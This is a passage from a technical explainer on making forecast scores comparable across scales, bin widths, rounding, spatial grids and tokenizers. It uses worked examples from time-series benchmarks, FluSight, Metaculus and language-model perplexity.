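Both models are badly wrong about the second quantity, and Model 1 is ten times as sharp on the first. Model 2 still has the better average CRPS, because nearly all of the average comes from the second quantity. Model 2 also has a slightly better NLL, because the NLL steeply penalises outcomes more than five standard deviations from the centre. Model 1 is better only on the scaled CRPS. Two outcomes are too few to show which model is better, but the example shows that outliers can strongly affect a comparison by NLL even though differences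 in scale do not.

Equal weight isn't always the aim. If the outcomes are disease cases by county, local scale invariance removes the extra weight of populous counties, so each resident of a small county counts for more than each resident of a large one. Bolin and Wallin give this as a reason to prefer a scale-dependent score.

### Dividing by a naive forecast's error

Another repair is to divide the errors on each series by the typical error of a very simple forecast. In the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler proposed in 2006, the divisor is

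a = average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the series' history

where m is the length of a season, such as 12 for monthly data. This is the average error of someone who always repeats the value from one season earlier. The MASE is the average of |error|/a over all series and dates. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, apply the same divisor to probabilistic forecasts. Their scaled quantile loss replaces the absolute error with twice the quantile loss at the nine levels from 10% to 90%. They note that the M4 and M5 forecasting competitions used equivalent scores.

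If successive weeks are independent, the wholesaler's weekly sales change by an average of 4.5 kg for saffron and 451,000 kg for flour. Dividing each product's CRPS by its average change gives a mean score of 0.50 for Model A and 1.30 for Model B, so Model B, whose saffron forecasts are useless, no longer has the better average. The scaled score is still proper because the divisor is calculated only from past sales and so doesn't depend on the outcome.

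Scaled errors become very large when the divisor, a, is close to zero. Suppose a product sold only one unit in the last 100 weeks. Only two of the 99 weekly changes are nonzero, so a is about 0.02, and a forecast that is off by one unit has a scaled error of 49.5. One such product can outweigh dozens of others in the average. Shchur and colleagues checked that their tasks don't cause this problem.

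The divisor also depends on the chosen season length, m. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) uses m = 4 for weekly data, while an analyst who compares each week with the same week a year earlier would use 52 and get a different score for the same forecasts. Shchur and colleagues warn that a software update can change the season length a program infers from the dates. Because a is the same for the whole series, dividing by it balances one series against another but leaves the owner's tourist months with more weight than her quiet ones.

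### Ratios to a baseline

A skill score compares a model with a baseline on the same outcomes:

skill = 1 − S/S₀

where S is the model's average score and S₀ is the baseline's. A skill of 0.2 means that the model's error is 20% lower than the baseline's. On one dataset, the division can't change the ranking, because every model has the same divisor. Once an evaluator averages the ratios S/S₀ over several datasets, the baseline determines how much each dataset counts.

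Suppose two models each forecast hospital admissions and electricity demand. Model A's average errors are 3 patients and 450 megawatts, and Model B's are 6 patients and 300 megawatts. Repeating the latest value as the forecast gives errors of 12 patients and 300 megawatts. Repeating last year's value gives 6 patients and 900 megawatts.

| Way of averaging | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
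| Plain average of the errors | 226.5 | 153 | B |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios to the latest value | 0.875 | 0.750 | B |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios to last year's value | 0.500 | 0.667 | A |
| Geometric mean of ratios to the latest value | 0.612 | 0.707 | A |
| Geometric mean of ratios to last year's value | 0.500 | 0.577 | A |

Changing the baseline can change which model has the lowest arithmetic mean of error ratios, but not which has the lowest geometric mean. The geometric mean of a model's ratios equals the geometric mean of its errors divided by the geometric mean of the baseline's errors, and the divisor is the same for every model. Fleming and Wallace made this argument for computer benchmarks in 1986. The geometric mean also treats proportional changes symmetrically, so halving the error on one dataset cancels doubling it on another.

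This symmetry means that one very small ratio can outweigh many larger ones. Suppose a model's error is twice the baseline's on nine datasets but a thousandth of the baseline's on a tenth that is almost perfectly predictable. The geometric mean of these ratios is 0.935, so the model appears to beat the baseline. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, which would raise the mean to 1.18. However, if any ratio reaches a limit, the ranking of models can depend on the choice of baseline.

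None of these ratios suits a density's NLL, which can be zero or negative, so evaluators should average differences in NLL instead.

Skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper, because the baseline's error depends on the outcome. The problem is worst when an evaluator computes a ratio for each case. Suppose the owner believes there is a 60% chance that sales will be $600,000 and a 40% chance that they will be $500,000. Her median is $600,000, and reporting it minimizes her expected absolute error. If the evaluator divides her error by that of a baseline that predicts $490,000, however, her expected ratio is 4.0 if she reports $600,000 and 0.55 if she reports $500,000. She therefore has an incentive to move her report towards the baseline, because a miss produces a very large ratio when the baseline was nearly right.

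The incentive almost disappears if the evaluator first averages both scores over many cases, because no single outcome then changes the divisor much. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, say that such ratios of averages are strictly improper but that forecasters consider them largely unproblematic. The geometric mean, which averages logarithms, is also improper. In their simulation, the logarithm of the outcome had a standard deviation of 1. When they took the logarithm of each CRPS before averaging, a forecaster did best by stating 0.9, so the score rewarded overconfidence. Evaluators should therefore take an ordinary average within each dataset and use the geometric mean only to combine datasets.

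### Ranks and win rates

Ranks avoid baselines altogether. The evaluator ranks the models on each dataset and averages the ranks. The win rate is the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen dataset, with ties counting as half a win. With M models, the two are linked by

win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1)/(M − 1)

so they always give the same order. Shchur and colleagues prove that Elo ratings, which come from chess, also give this order if every model has a score on every dataset.

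Ranks don't reflect the size of a win, and they depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two datasets and loses to it on a third. With only these two models, A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Now add two models that are worse than both A and B on the first two datasets but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2.0, while B's average stays at 1.67, so B now leads even though neither model's forecasts have changed.

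Ranking the models on each case separately would also reward bluffing. The bluffer who always claimed certainty had a better Brier score than the honest owner in seven of the ten months, so his average rank would be 1.3 and hers 1.7, even though his total penalty was higher.

### When models skipped different cases

Models often have forecasts for different weeks or places. In the next example, B made no forecasts in the hard weeks.

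| Model | Average error, easy weeks | Average error, hard weeks | Plain average | Relative skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 55 | 0.81 |
| B | 12 | None | 12 | 1.14 |
| C | 11 | 130 | 70.5 | 1.08 |

B has by far the best plain average, although it had the largest error of the three in the easy weeks. Bosse and colleagues use pairwise relative skill, which corrects for this. For each pair of models, the evaluator divides one model's average score by the other's, using only the cases both forecast. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios to all the others, and lower is better. On the weeks they share, B's error is 1.20 times A's and 1.09 times C's, so its relative skill is 1.14. The method ranks A first and B last.

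The pairwise comparison can't show how B would have done in the hard weeks it skipped. If B would have made very large errors, skipping those weeks still helped its score, so a team can gain by not forecasting whenever it expects to do worse than its rivals. The result also depends on which rivals are included, and large quantities still dominate the average within each pair.

Filling in missing scores keeps a model from benefiting when it produces no forecast. When a model fails on a task in fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues give it the error of Seasonal Naive, a baseline that repeats the values from one season earlier. If a pretrained model has already seen a task's data during training, they replace its result with the score of an older model that hadn't seen any of the data. Dropping the task for that model alone would mean comparing averages over different tasks.

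### Scoring the logarithm of epidemic counts

An evaluator can also transform the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. Bosse and colleagues tested this on the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where teams submitted 23 quantiles for weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. They compared seven models in 32 locations, using forecasts made between March 2021 and December 2022. They added 1 to every count to allow for zeros, took the natural logarithm, and computed the weighted interval score (WIS) on both the original and the logarithmic scale.

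On the original scale, scores grew almost in proportion to the size of the forecast. The fitted relationship for cases two weeks ahead implies that a forecast with a median of 100,000 would have a weighted interval score (WIS) about 3,200 times that of a forecast with a median of 10. On the logarithmic scale, the two expected scores differed by a factor of about 2, with the smaller forecast scoring worse. On the square-root scale, they differed by a factor of more than 10.

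For a point forecast, the score on the logarithmic scale is the absolute value of ln(forecast/outcome), which is close to the percentage error when the forecast is close to the outcome. If cases grow exponentially from a known starting value, this score after t weeks is t times the absolute error in the average weekly growth rate. On the original scale, by contrast, underestimating the weekly growth rate by 0.2 for four weeks gives an absolute error only 45% as large as overestimating it by 0.2.

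For a single forecast target, the models ranked mostly the same on both scales. Their rankings by average score differed noticeably between the scales, and more so at longer horizons. The hub's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, came first on both scales. The ILM-EKF model did better for cases on the logarithmic scale, which penalized its overshooting less. The hub's baseline did worse on the logarithmic scale because it often assigned substantial probability to zero, and an interval that includes zero is very wide on that scale.

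The original and logarithmic scales penalize different errors. On the original scale, the largest penalties came when forecasters predicted further growth after a wave had peaked, as in Germany in May 2022. On the logarithmic scale, missing the start of a new wave counted for more, as in Germany in July 2021, when the numbers were still low. The original scale is more relevant to a hospital planner who needs to know how many beds to prepare. Bracher and colleagues defend the extra weight it gives to large outbreaks. For a health agency that wants early warning, the logarithmic scale is a better fit, and Bosse and colleagues recommend using it alongside the original scale.

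The constant added before taking logarithms also affects how much weight each location receives. With 0.001 instead of 1, the smallest locations received the largest weight. With a very large constant, the weights were close to those on the original scale. Bosse and colleagues say the constant makes little difference to counts more than five times its size.

The transformed score stays proper because the transformation only changes the quantity being forecast. Dividing forecasts and outcomes by a location's population, or by the last count known when the forecast was made, also keeps the score proper. Dividing by the count observed later can make it improper.

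### What time series benchmarks do now

Developers of pretrained forecasting models test them on dozens of datasets, from electricity use to retail sales. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) introduced *GIFT-Eval*, a benchmark with 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length. They divided each model's scores by Seasonal Naive's scores and reported the model's average rank by CRPS. The leaderboard later switched to the geometric mean of the ratios, according to a note in its code, Hugging Face's *GIFT-Eval / src /utils.py*.

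That approach is now standard. In *It's TIME*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) use the geometric mean of ratios to Seasonal Naive for a benchmark of 98 tasks, and fev-bench subtracts such a mean from 1 to get a skill score. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* reports the geometric mean as its main result and the average rank as its second. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses fev-bench's skill score and win rate but takes the last observed value as its baseline, so the sizes of the two benchmarks' skill scores can't be compared. The choice of baseline doesn't affect WhatIf-Bench's ranking.

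The ratio balances datasets against each other, but not the series within a dataset. GIFT-Eval's CRPS is a weighted quantile loss, which sums the losses over all series in a dataset and divides by the total size of the outcomes. If one series has huge values and a hundred others have small ones, the dataset's score therefore mostly reflects accuracy on that one series. Shchur and colleagues chose the scaled quantile loss to avoid this.

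The choice between ranks and ratios changes where some models place. The table gives fev-bench's results by scaled quantile loss for nine of its 21 models. Higher is better in both columns.

| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |
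| AutoETS | 33.0% | −26.8% |
| LightGBM | 31.8% | 21.0% |
| Seasonal Naive | 19.6% | 0.0% |

The top three are the same on both measures, but the order of the next three is reversed. AutoETS, a classical statistical method, has a higher win rate than LightGBM and Seasonal Naive, yet its typical error is 27% larger than Seasonal Naive's. It must have done extremely badly on some tasks, which the win rate doesn't reflect. Its skill score for point forecasts is slightly positive, at 2.3%, so the problem was mainly its uncertainty estimates.

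In GIFT-Eval's original results, the best model by CRPS also differed from the best by average rank in three of the seven subject areas. For sales data, TFT had the best CRPS ratio, 0.364, just ahead of TimesFM at 0.365, but its average rank was 8.0, compared with 2.75 for TimesFM.

Giving every subject area or every data frequency the same total weight left fev-bench's ranking nearly unchanged. Weighting mattered more in *When, Not How Much* (2026), which tested models on sparse events. One comparison involving TimesFM-2.5 reversed when every series counted equally instead of every test period. The reversal came mainly from 145 test periods, fewer than 0.4% of the total, and most of these were in series with only one or two test periods.

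Small gaps between models can also be due to the choice of datasets. Shchur and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from their own set, with replacement, and recomputed the comparisons between models, repeating this 1,000 times. Chronos-2's lead held up, but neither TiRex nor TimesFM-2.5 was clearly better than the other. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) applies a similar check to GIFT-Eval and TIME, but groups results that differ only in forecast length, since these are unlikely to be independent. This reduces GIFT-Eval's 97 results to 55 groups.

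## Forecasts with different bins, rounding or grids

Two models can forecast the same quantity in the same unit and still have incomparable NLLs, because one divides the possible values more finely than the other. Suppose an outcome lies between 0 and 100, and two forecasters both consider every value equally likely. Anna uses ten bins and gives each 10%, so her NLL is ln 10 = 2.303 nats. Ben uses a hundred bins and gives each 1%, so his NLL is ln 100 = 4.605 nats. Their NLLs differ only because their forecasts have different output resolutions. Output resolution is how finely a model divides the possible values when it assigns probabilities.

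The probability of a narrow bin is roughly the density times the bin's width w. Taking minus the logarithm gives

NLL of the bin ≈ NLL of the density − ln w

In the example, the density is 0.01 everywhere, so its NLL is 4.605 nats. Anna's bins are 10 wide, which lowers the NLL by 2.303 nats, and Ben's are 1 wide, which leaves it unchanged. Halving the bin width adds about 0.693 nats for any forecast.

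### Dividing by the width or merging the bins

An analyst can make the scores comparable by dividing each bin's probability by its width w, which adds ln w to the NLL. Anna and Ben then both score 4.605. This assumes the probability is spread evenly within each bin, which the forecaster may not have meant. The assumption raises the expected NLL only slightly if the bins are narrow compared with the forecast's spread. If the shop owner cuts her bell curve into bins $100,000 wide, equal to her standard deviation, treating the curve as flat within each bin raises her expected NLL by 0.04 nats. With $200,000 bins, it rises by about 0.15 nats.

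Very wide bins at the end of a range are more of a problem. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, the FluSight flu challenge used bins of 0.1 percentage points up to 13% and then a single bin from 13% to 100%. That last bin is 870 times as wide as the others, and no sensible forecaster would spread probability evenly across it. A bin such as "above $600,000" has no upper limit, so the analyst would have to invent one to calculate the bin's width.

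The alternative is to merge bins until both forecasts use the same ones. If Ben adds up his probabilities in groups of ten, he scores 2.303, like Anna. Merging requires no assumption about how probability is spread within a bin, but it discards the finer forecast's detail. The merged bins must also have edges that both forecasts share. If one forecast has edges at 0, 10, 20 and so on, and the other at 0, 15, 30 and so on, the narrowest common bins are 30 wide.

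*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) compares models that give densities with models that give bin probabilities by dividing the range of outcomes into ten bins and computing each density model's probability for every bin. Ten bins can hide large differences between models. For example, if two normal forecasts with standard deviations of 1 and 2 are centred in a bin 10 units wide and the outcome lands at the centre, their binned NLLs are about 0 and 0.01 nats, but their density NLLs differ by 0.69 nats.

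The two repairs can also produce different winners. Suppose the outcome is 37.4. Anna gave 30% to the bin from 30 to 40. Ben gave 25% to the same range, including 5% to the bin from 37 to 38.

| Comparison | Anna's NLL | Ben's NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| After dividing by bin width | 3.51 | 3.00 |
| After merging into ten bins | 1.20 | 1.39 |

Dividing by width rewards Ben for concentrating probability near 37, and merging does not. If a contest's rules limited Anna to ten bins, merging is fairer because she could not be more precise. If users need the extra precision and her model can't provide it, dividing by width is more relevant.

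### Spikes on repeated values

A density NLL has the opposite weakness when outcomes repeat exact values. The quality ratings in two wine datasets take only the values 3 to 8, according to *MCD* (2022), a paper that used them to test methods of estimating densities. Suppose a model knows nothing about individual wines and gives each rating a probability of 1/6, in the form of a narrow bell curve with standard deviation s. The density at the outcome is then (1/6) × 0.399/s, so

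NLL = ln 6 + 0.919 + ln s = 2.711 + ln s

| Width of each spike (s) | NLL, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | −1.89 |
| 0.001 | −4.20 |
| 0.000001 | −11.10 |

A useful model that has a typical error of 0.6 rating points, and correctly states its uncertainty, scores 0.91. The ignorant model beats it once the ignorant model's spikes are narrower than about 0.165 points, and the lead grows without limit as the spikes narrow. Even a model that puts only 1% of its probability into spikes one millionth of a point wide scores −6.5 or better, whatever it does with the other 99%.

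MCD's own method did much worse than two rivals on the wine data, and the paper suggests the repeated ratings as a possible cause. A rival with narrower peaks at the six ratings would have a better NLL even if it predicted the ratings no better. These results are therefore weak evidence about which method forecasts wine quality best.

The same thing can happen with counts or with prices recorded to the cent. *C2FAR* (2023), which presents a time-series forecasting model, reports that some practitioners wrongly believe that normalizing discrete data makes them continuous. Dividing six ratings by their standard deviation produces six other values, and a model can place spikes on those just as easily. *C2FAR* describes its model's ability to produce spikes as "a feature, not a bug", because realistic samples should repeat the values that real data repeat. That is a good reason to allow spikes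 in a forecast, but it doesn't justify ranking models by how narrow their spikes are.

Kohonen and Suomela, who won on one of the datasets in the 2005 Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge, pointed out this weakness afterward. Quiñonero Candela and colleagues had set up the contest to test whether machine learning methods could produce good probabilistic predictions as well as point predictions. *n-MeRCI* (2019) describes the contest's two regression scores as squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes, and the average density NLL. The density NLL spread despite Kohonen and Suomela's objection. *Exploring Prediction Uncertainty in Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2016) credits the challenge with proposing it and says that machine learning researchers have since largely adopted it for probabilistic regression.

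### Scoring rounded outcomes

The most direct remedy is to score the probability of every value that would have rounded to the recorded one. If the rounding step is h and F is the forecast's cumulative curve, that probability is

P = F(y + h/2) − F(y − h/2)

The ignorant wine model now scores ln 6, or 1.79 nats, however narrow its spikes are. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, centred on the correct rating, gives that rating a probability of 59.5% and scores 0.52. Since P can't exceed 1, no model can score below zero. The analyst needs to know the rounding rule because it determines the interval. If a shop drops the cents instead of rounding to the nearest dollar, the interval runs from y to y + 1.

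Another remedy, called dequantisation, adds random noise to each outcome, spread evenly over the rounding interval, and then scores the density at the noisy value. amatsukawa, in *variational dequantizer*, explains it for images, whose brightness values computers typically store as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The average of a negative logarithm is at least the negative logarithm of the average. Writing f for the density and u for the noise, we get

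average of −ln f(y + u) ≥ −ln(P/h) = −ln P + ln h

With whole numbers, h is 1 and ln h is zero. The average density NLL on noisy outcomes is therefore never lower than the NLL of the rounding interval, so it can't be negative either. The two NLLs are equal only if the density is flat across the interval.

For the bell curve centred on the correct rating, the average over the noise is 0.524 nats, barely above the interval's 0.519. For the ignorant model with spikes 0.1 wide, the average is about 4.6, far above 1.79. Dequantisation therefore penalises a spiky forecast heavily even when its probabilities for the actual ratings are reasonable. It works best if modellers also add the noise to their training data. A more flexible version learns the shape of the noise from the data, which can tighten the bound, but the analyst must then account for the noise's density in the score.

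The CRPS needs no rounding interval or noise, because narrowing a spike hardly changes the score. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) notes that both the CRPS and the NLL extend directly to counts, provided the NLL uses probabilities instead of densities.

The ranked probability score is the equivalent of the CRPS for ordered categories. It adds up the squared errors of the cumulative probabilities. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains that the score also works for counts with no upper limit. But its size depends on the number of bins. If the outcome is 37.4, Anna's uniform forecast scores 1.05 with ten bins and Ben's scores 9.90 with a hundred. Multiplying each score by its bin width gives 10.5 and 9.9, which differ slightly because the coarser bins locate the outcome less precisely.

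### FluSight's credit for neighbouring bins

FluSight shows what can go wrong when organizers try to soften the effect of narrow bins. In this challenge, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), teams forecast the share of outpatient visits due to flu-like illness and the timing and height of the season's peak. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* reports that the organizers introduced logarithmic scoring in 2014–15 and modified it before the next season. In 2015–16, they counted the probability a team gave to the bin containing the outcome and to the bin on each side of it, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*.

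They later credited five bins on each side for the weekly illness share, so any probability within about half a percentage point counted in full. For the timing of the season, they credited one week on each side. With d neighbours on each side, the penalty was

−ln(p at the outcome + p of the d bins below it + p of the d bins above it)

and the organizers capped it at 10 nats. Bracher and colleagues note that the cap alone makes the score improper.

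Crediting eleven bins instead of one also changes the scale. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over the 130 bins from 0% to 13% scores 4.87 nats when one bin is credited and 2.47 when eleven are, provided the outcome isn't near either end of the range. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) notes that studies credited different widths and that the effect of this choice was unclear.

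*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions* (Bracher, 2019) proves that crediting neighbouring bins makes the score improper. The FluSight penalty equals the ordinary NLL of a blurred forecast, minus the constant ln(2d + 1), where blurring replaces each bin's probability with the average over that bin and its d neighbours on each side. Since the ordinary NLL is proper, a forecaster gets the best expected score when her blurred forecast matches her beliefs, which gives her an incentive to submit a forecast sharper than her beliefs.

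Bracher worked out the best report for several beliefs about the week of the flu peak, with one neighbouring week credited on each side.

| What the forecaster believes | Best report | Expected penalty, honest | Expected penalty, best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 3, 4, 5: one third each | Week 4: 100% | 0.270 | 0 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12 | Weeks 3 to 5: 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.447 | 0.375 |
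| Weeks 2 to 6: 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | Weeks 3 and 5: 1/2 each | 0.637 | 0.462 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 60%, 20%, 12.5%, 5%, 2.5% | Week 3: 91%; week 5: 9% | 0.417 | 0.256 |

In the last two rows, the best report gives no probability at all to the week that the forecaster considers most likely.

Bracher applied the same method to the national forecasts that a team from Los Alamos submitted in 2016/17. The altered forecasts scored better on average for all seven targets. For the illness share one week ahead, the penalty fell from 0.30 to 0.19, but the altered distributions consisted of separate spikes that would have been of little use to health officials. Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose, but warned that teams could do it unknowingly by tuning their models to the official score. At least one paper, *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative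 one-week-ahead distributions*, partly avoided this risk by using the single-bin score to choose the weights of its combined forecast.

Nicholas Reich and colleagues, who had used the score in an earlier evaluation, replied to a shorter version of Bracher's argument with a letter about which scores are useful in public health. They had already acknowledged that the score was improper, but had defended it as a measure of accuracy "of practical significance". Officials do care whether a forecast is within half a point, and late reports change the flu figures. Merging bins into wider ones with fixed edges can meet that need and keep the score proper, because the edges don't move with the outcome as FluSight's credited window did. Bracher suggested ranking teams by a proper score and reporting more intuitive measures alongside it.

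The CDC switched to the single-bin score in 2019–20, a change that *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* links to this exchange. The paper also notes that fixed bins tend to make forecasts score worse in severe seasons. This is probably because uncertainty grows with the size of an epidemic, so the probability spreads over more bins. When the researchers forecast flu in small areas, they rescaled the bins so that each area's peak fell in the same bin as its region's.

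### Metaculus and the uniform baseline

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, also has to score numeric questions with very different ranges. A forecaster submits a distribution over a range that the question specifies, such as $0 to $1 million. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares the density at the outcome with that of a uniform forecast. It measures density per full range instead of per dollar, so the uniform forecast has a density of 1 if no outcome can fall outside the range. The formula is

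Baseline score = 100 × [ln(density) − ln(baseline density)] / 2

Higher is better on this Metaculus score, and a forecaster earns 50 points for each nat by which she beats the uniform forecast. The uniform forecast reserves 5% for each open end of the range, so the baseline density is 0.95 if outcomes can fall beyond one end and 0.9 if they can fall beyond both. When the outcome falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the probability the forecaster gave to outcomes beyond that end, as it would for a yes-or-no question.

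Measuring density per range removes the effect of units, but makes the score depend on the range. Even if the shop owner's forecast is exactly right, with a standard deviation of $100,000, her expected score depends on how wide a range the question's author chose.

| Range of the question | Expected lead over the uniform forecast | Expected Baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1 million | 0.88 nats | 44 |
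| $0 to $2 million | 1.58 nats | 79 |
| $0 to $5 million | 2.49 nats | 125 |

Her forecast is the same in every row, but the uniform forecast gets worse as the range widens. Each doubling of the range adds 35 points to her score. Everyone's score on a question shifts equally, so the order of forecasters on that question stays the same. But forecasters can raise their average across questions by choosing ones with needlessly wide ranges. Metaculus also publishes a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others on the same question, so the uniform baseline cancels.

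A comparison with a uniform baseline still depends on the question's range when forecasts are scored by CRPS. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* reports an average CRPS on numeric questions of 0.096 for the site's community forecast and 0.172 for a uniform forecast. The gap would probably have been larger if the question ranges had been wider.

The range also limits how precise a forecast can be. Forecasters who use Metaculus's programming interface submit 201 cumulative probabilities, which define 200 bins. Each bin must hold between 0.005% and 20% of the probability, so its density per range lies between 0.01 and 40, though the FAQ gives the upper limit as about 35. On a question with a range of $0 to $20 million, each bin is $100,000 wide. The owner would want to put 34% in each of the two bins next to $500,000, but she could put at most 20% in each.

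The upper limit also caps the gain from spikes but doesn't eliminate it. In the GitHub discussion *Closed lower bound questions are misleading in UI vs API*, jkraybill asked about a question whose only possible answers are 0, 1 and 2, but which the site treats as continuous. He proposed putting a third of the probability in the bin for each answer and the minimum everywhere else, and a reply confirmed that this would maximize his score. Under the 20% limit, he could still reach a density of 35 to 40 at every possible answer, so a forecaster who knows only that the answer is a whole number would gain about 180 points.

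A spike can also land in the wrong bin. In *Numeric forecasting has problems when bots forecast the same value for percentiles*, CodexVeritas reported this for a question with a range of 0 to 20 and an answer of 12. With 200 bins, every whole number falls exactly on a bin edge, and the software put a bot's probability just below the correct bin. A density near the floor of 0.01 instead of near the cap lowers the log score by about 8 nats.

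Metaculus now avoids both problems with a separate format for discrete questions. It has one bin per possible answer and scores the probability the forecaster gave to the correct one. A forecaster who considers three answers equally likely then does no better than the uniform forecast.

### Why coverage can exceed 90%

Coarse outcomes affect interval coverage too, because many of them land exactly on the ends of an interval. Suppose the number of burglaries in a town each week follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with a mean of 2. The 5% quantile is 0, because the chance of no burglaries is 13.5%. The 95% quantile is 5, because the chance of 4 or fewer is only 94.7%. The central 90% interval therefore runs from 0 to 5 and contains 98.3% of outcomes, even though the forecast is correct.

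The interval from 0 to 4 contains 94.7% and the one from 0 to 3 contains 85.7%, so neither gives 90%. An analyst who expected 90% might mistakenly conclude that the forecaster is too cautious and tell her to narrow the interval. The excess over 90% shrinks as counts grow, from about 3 percentage points for a mean of 5 to 1 point for a mean of 100.

The treatment of ties matters just as much. If the analyst counts an outcome equal to an endpoint of the interval as a miss, coverage in the burglary example drops from 98.3% to 81.2%. Two programs that differ only in using "less than" or "less than or equal to" would lead to opposite conclusions about the same forecasts.

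The simplest fix is to compare the observed coverage with the average probability that the forecasts gave to their own intervals, endpoints included. In the example, the target becomes 98.3%. The alternative is to use the randomized PIT to give partial credit for outcomes at the endpoints. An outcome of 0 corresponds to PIT values from 0 to 0.135, and 63% of that range lies above 0.05, so it counts as 0.63 of a hit. An outcome of 5 counts as 0.07 of a hit. The expected coverage is then exactly 90%.

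Rounding a continuous outcome can push coverage in either direction. Suppose a forecaster's temperature forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 degree and correct 90% intervals. If a weather station rounds its readings to whole degrees but she doesn't round her intervals, average coverage falls to about 89%, because rounding adds a little error. If she also rounds the ends of her intervals to the nearest degree, and readings equal to an endpoint count as covered, average coverage rises to about 96%.

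### Weather models on different spatial grids

Weather models divide the map into cells, so their output also has a spatial resolution. A model with 5 km cells predicts different quantities from one with 25 km cells, because rainfall averaged over a large area varies less than rainfall at a point. Evaluators usually convert all forecasts and observations to a common grid, often the coarsest one, before comparing scores.

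To convert a rainfall forecast to a coarser grid, the analyst should average the fine cells inside each coarse cell. With a probabilistic forecast, this has to be done separately for each run of the model before computing the distribution. Averaging the cells' quantiles instead gives the wrong answer. If the errors in four cells are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 10 mm, each cell's 95% quantile is 16.4 mm above its mean, but the 95% quantile of the four-cell average is only 8.2 mm above the mean of that average.

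Evaluators also weight each cell by its area when they average over the map, because cells on a grid with equal steps of latitude and longitude differ in area. A cell at 60 degrees latitude covers half the area of one at the equator, and the regions beyond 60 degrees north and south contain a third of the cells but only 13% of the Earth's surface.

Scoring on a fine grid can make a detailed model look worse than a vague one. Suppose a storm drops 10 mm of rain on one cell in a row of five. A detailed model predicts the 10 mm but puts it one cell too far east. It gets one penalty for missing the rain where it fell and another for predicting rain where there was none, which meteorologists call the double penalty.

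| Forecast | Total absolute error | Total squared error | Absolute error of the five-cell average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in the neighbouring cell | 20 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 mm in every cell | 16 | 80 | 0 |
| No rain | 10 | 100 | 2 |

The forecast of no rain has the lowest absolute error, and the blurred forecast has the lowest squared error. When the analyst averages over the five cells, the detailed forecast is as good as the blurred one, and both beat the forecast of no rain. But a fixed coarse grid doesn't remove the double penalty if the storm and the forecast fall on opposite sides of a coarse cell's edge. Neighbourhood methods reduce this problem by comparing the share of rainy cells within overlapping windows of several sizes, which also shows at what scale a forecast becomes useful. The software library `scores` has a separate category for spatial measures.

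A probabilistic forecast can avoid much of the double penalty by spreading probability over the storm's possible locations. Suppose five runs of the detailed model each put the storm in a different cell. Together they give a forecast with a total CRPS of 8 mm over the five cells, compared with 10 mm for no rain, 16 mm for the blurred forecast and 20 mm for the single displaced storm. The double penalty on a single detailed run is therefore partly fair, because the run gives one exact location for the storm with no uncertainty.

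Cell-by-cell scores don't measure how the cells are related. Suppose one forecaster expects exactly one storm in a row of five cells, equally likely to be in any of them, and another gives each cell an independent 20% chance of a storm. They get the same score, although only the second gives a 33% chance of no storm in the row. A flood manager who needs the total rainfall over a river basin should score forecasts of that total directly.

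## Comparing language models that split text differently

A language model is also a probabilistic forecaster. It reads a text from the beginning and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a piece of text from a fixed list, such as a short word or part of a longer one. Developers use different programs, called tokenizers, to split text into tokens. One might keep "forecasting" whole while another splits it into "forecast" and "ing". A long token is usually harder to predict than a short one, so token length affects a language model's NLL much as bin width affects a numeric forecast's.

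Developers commonly report perplexity, which they calculate from the NLL per token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that has read "I really like" and has to predict "chocolate". Developers also call the average NLL over all such predictions the loss or the log-perplexity. Perplexity is its exponential:

perplexity = exp(total NLL / number of tokens)

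A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10.

### A higher perplexity with a better forecast

Suppose two models with different tokenizers predict the same text of 1,000 bytes. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an English letter takes up one.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 250 | 200 |
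| NLL per token, in nats | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Total NLL, in nats | 500 | 480 |
| Bits per byte | 0.721 | 0.692 |

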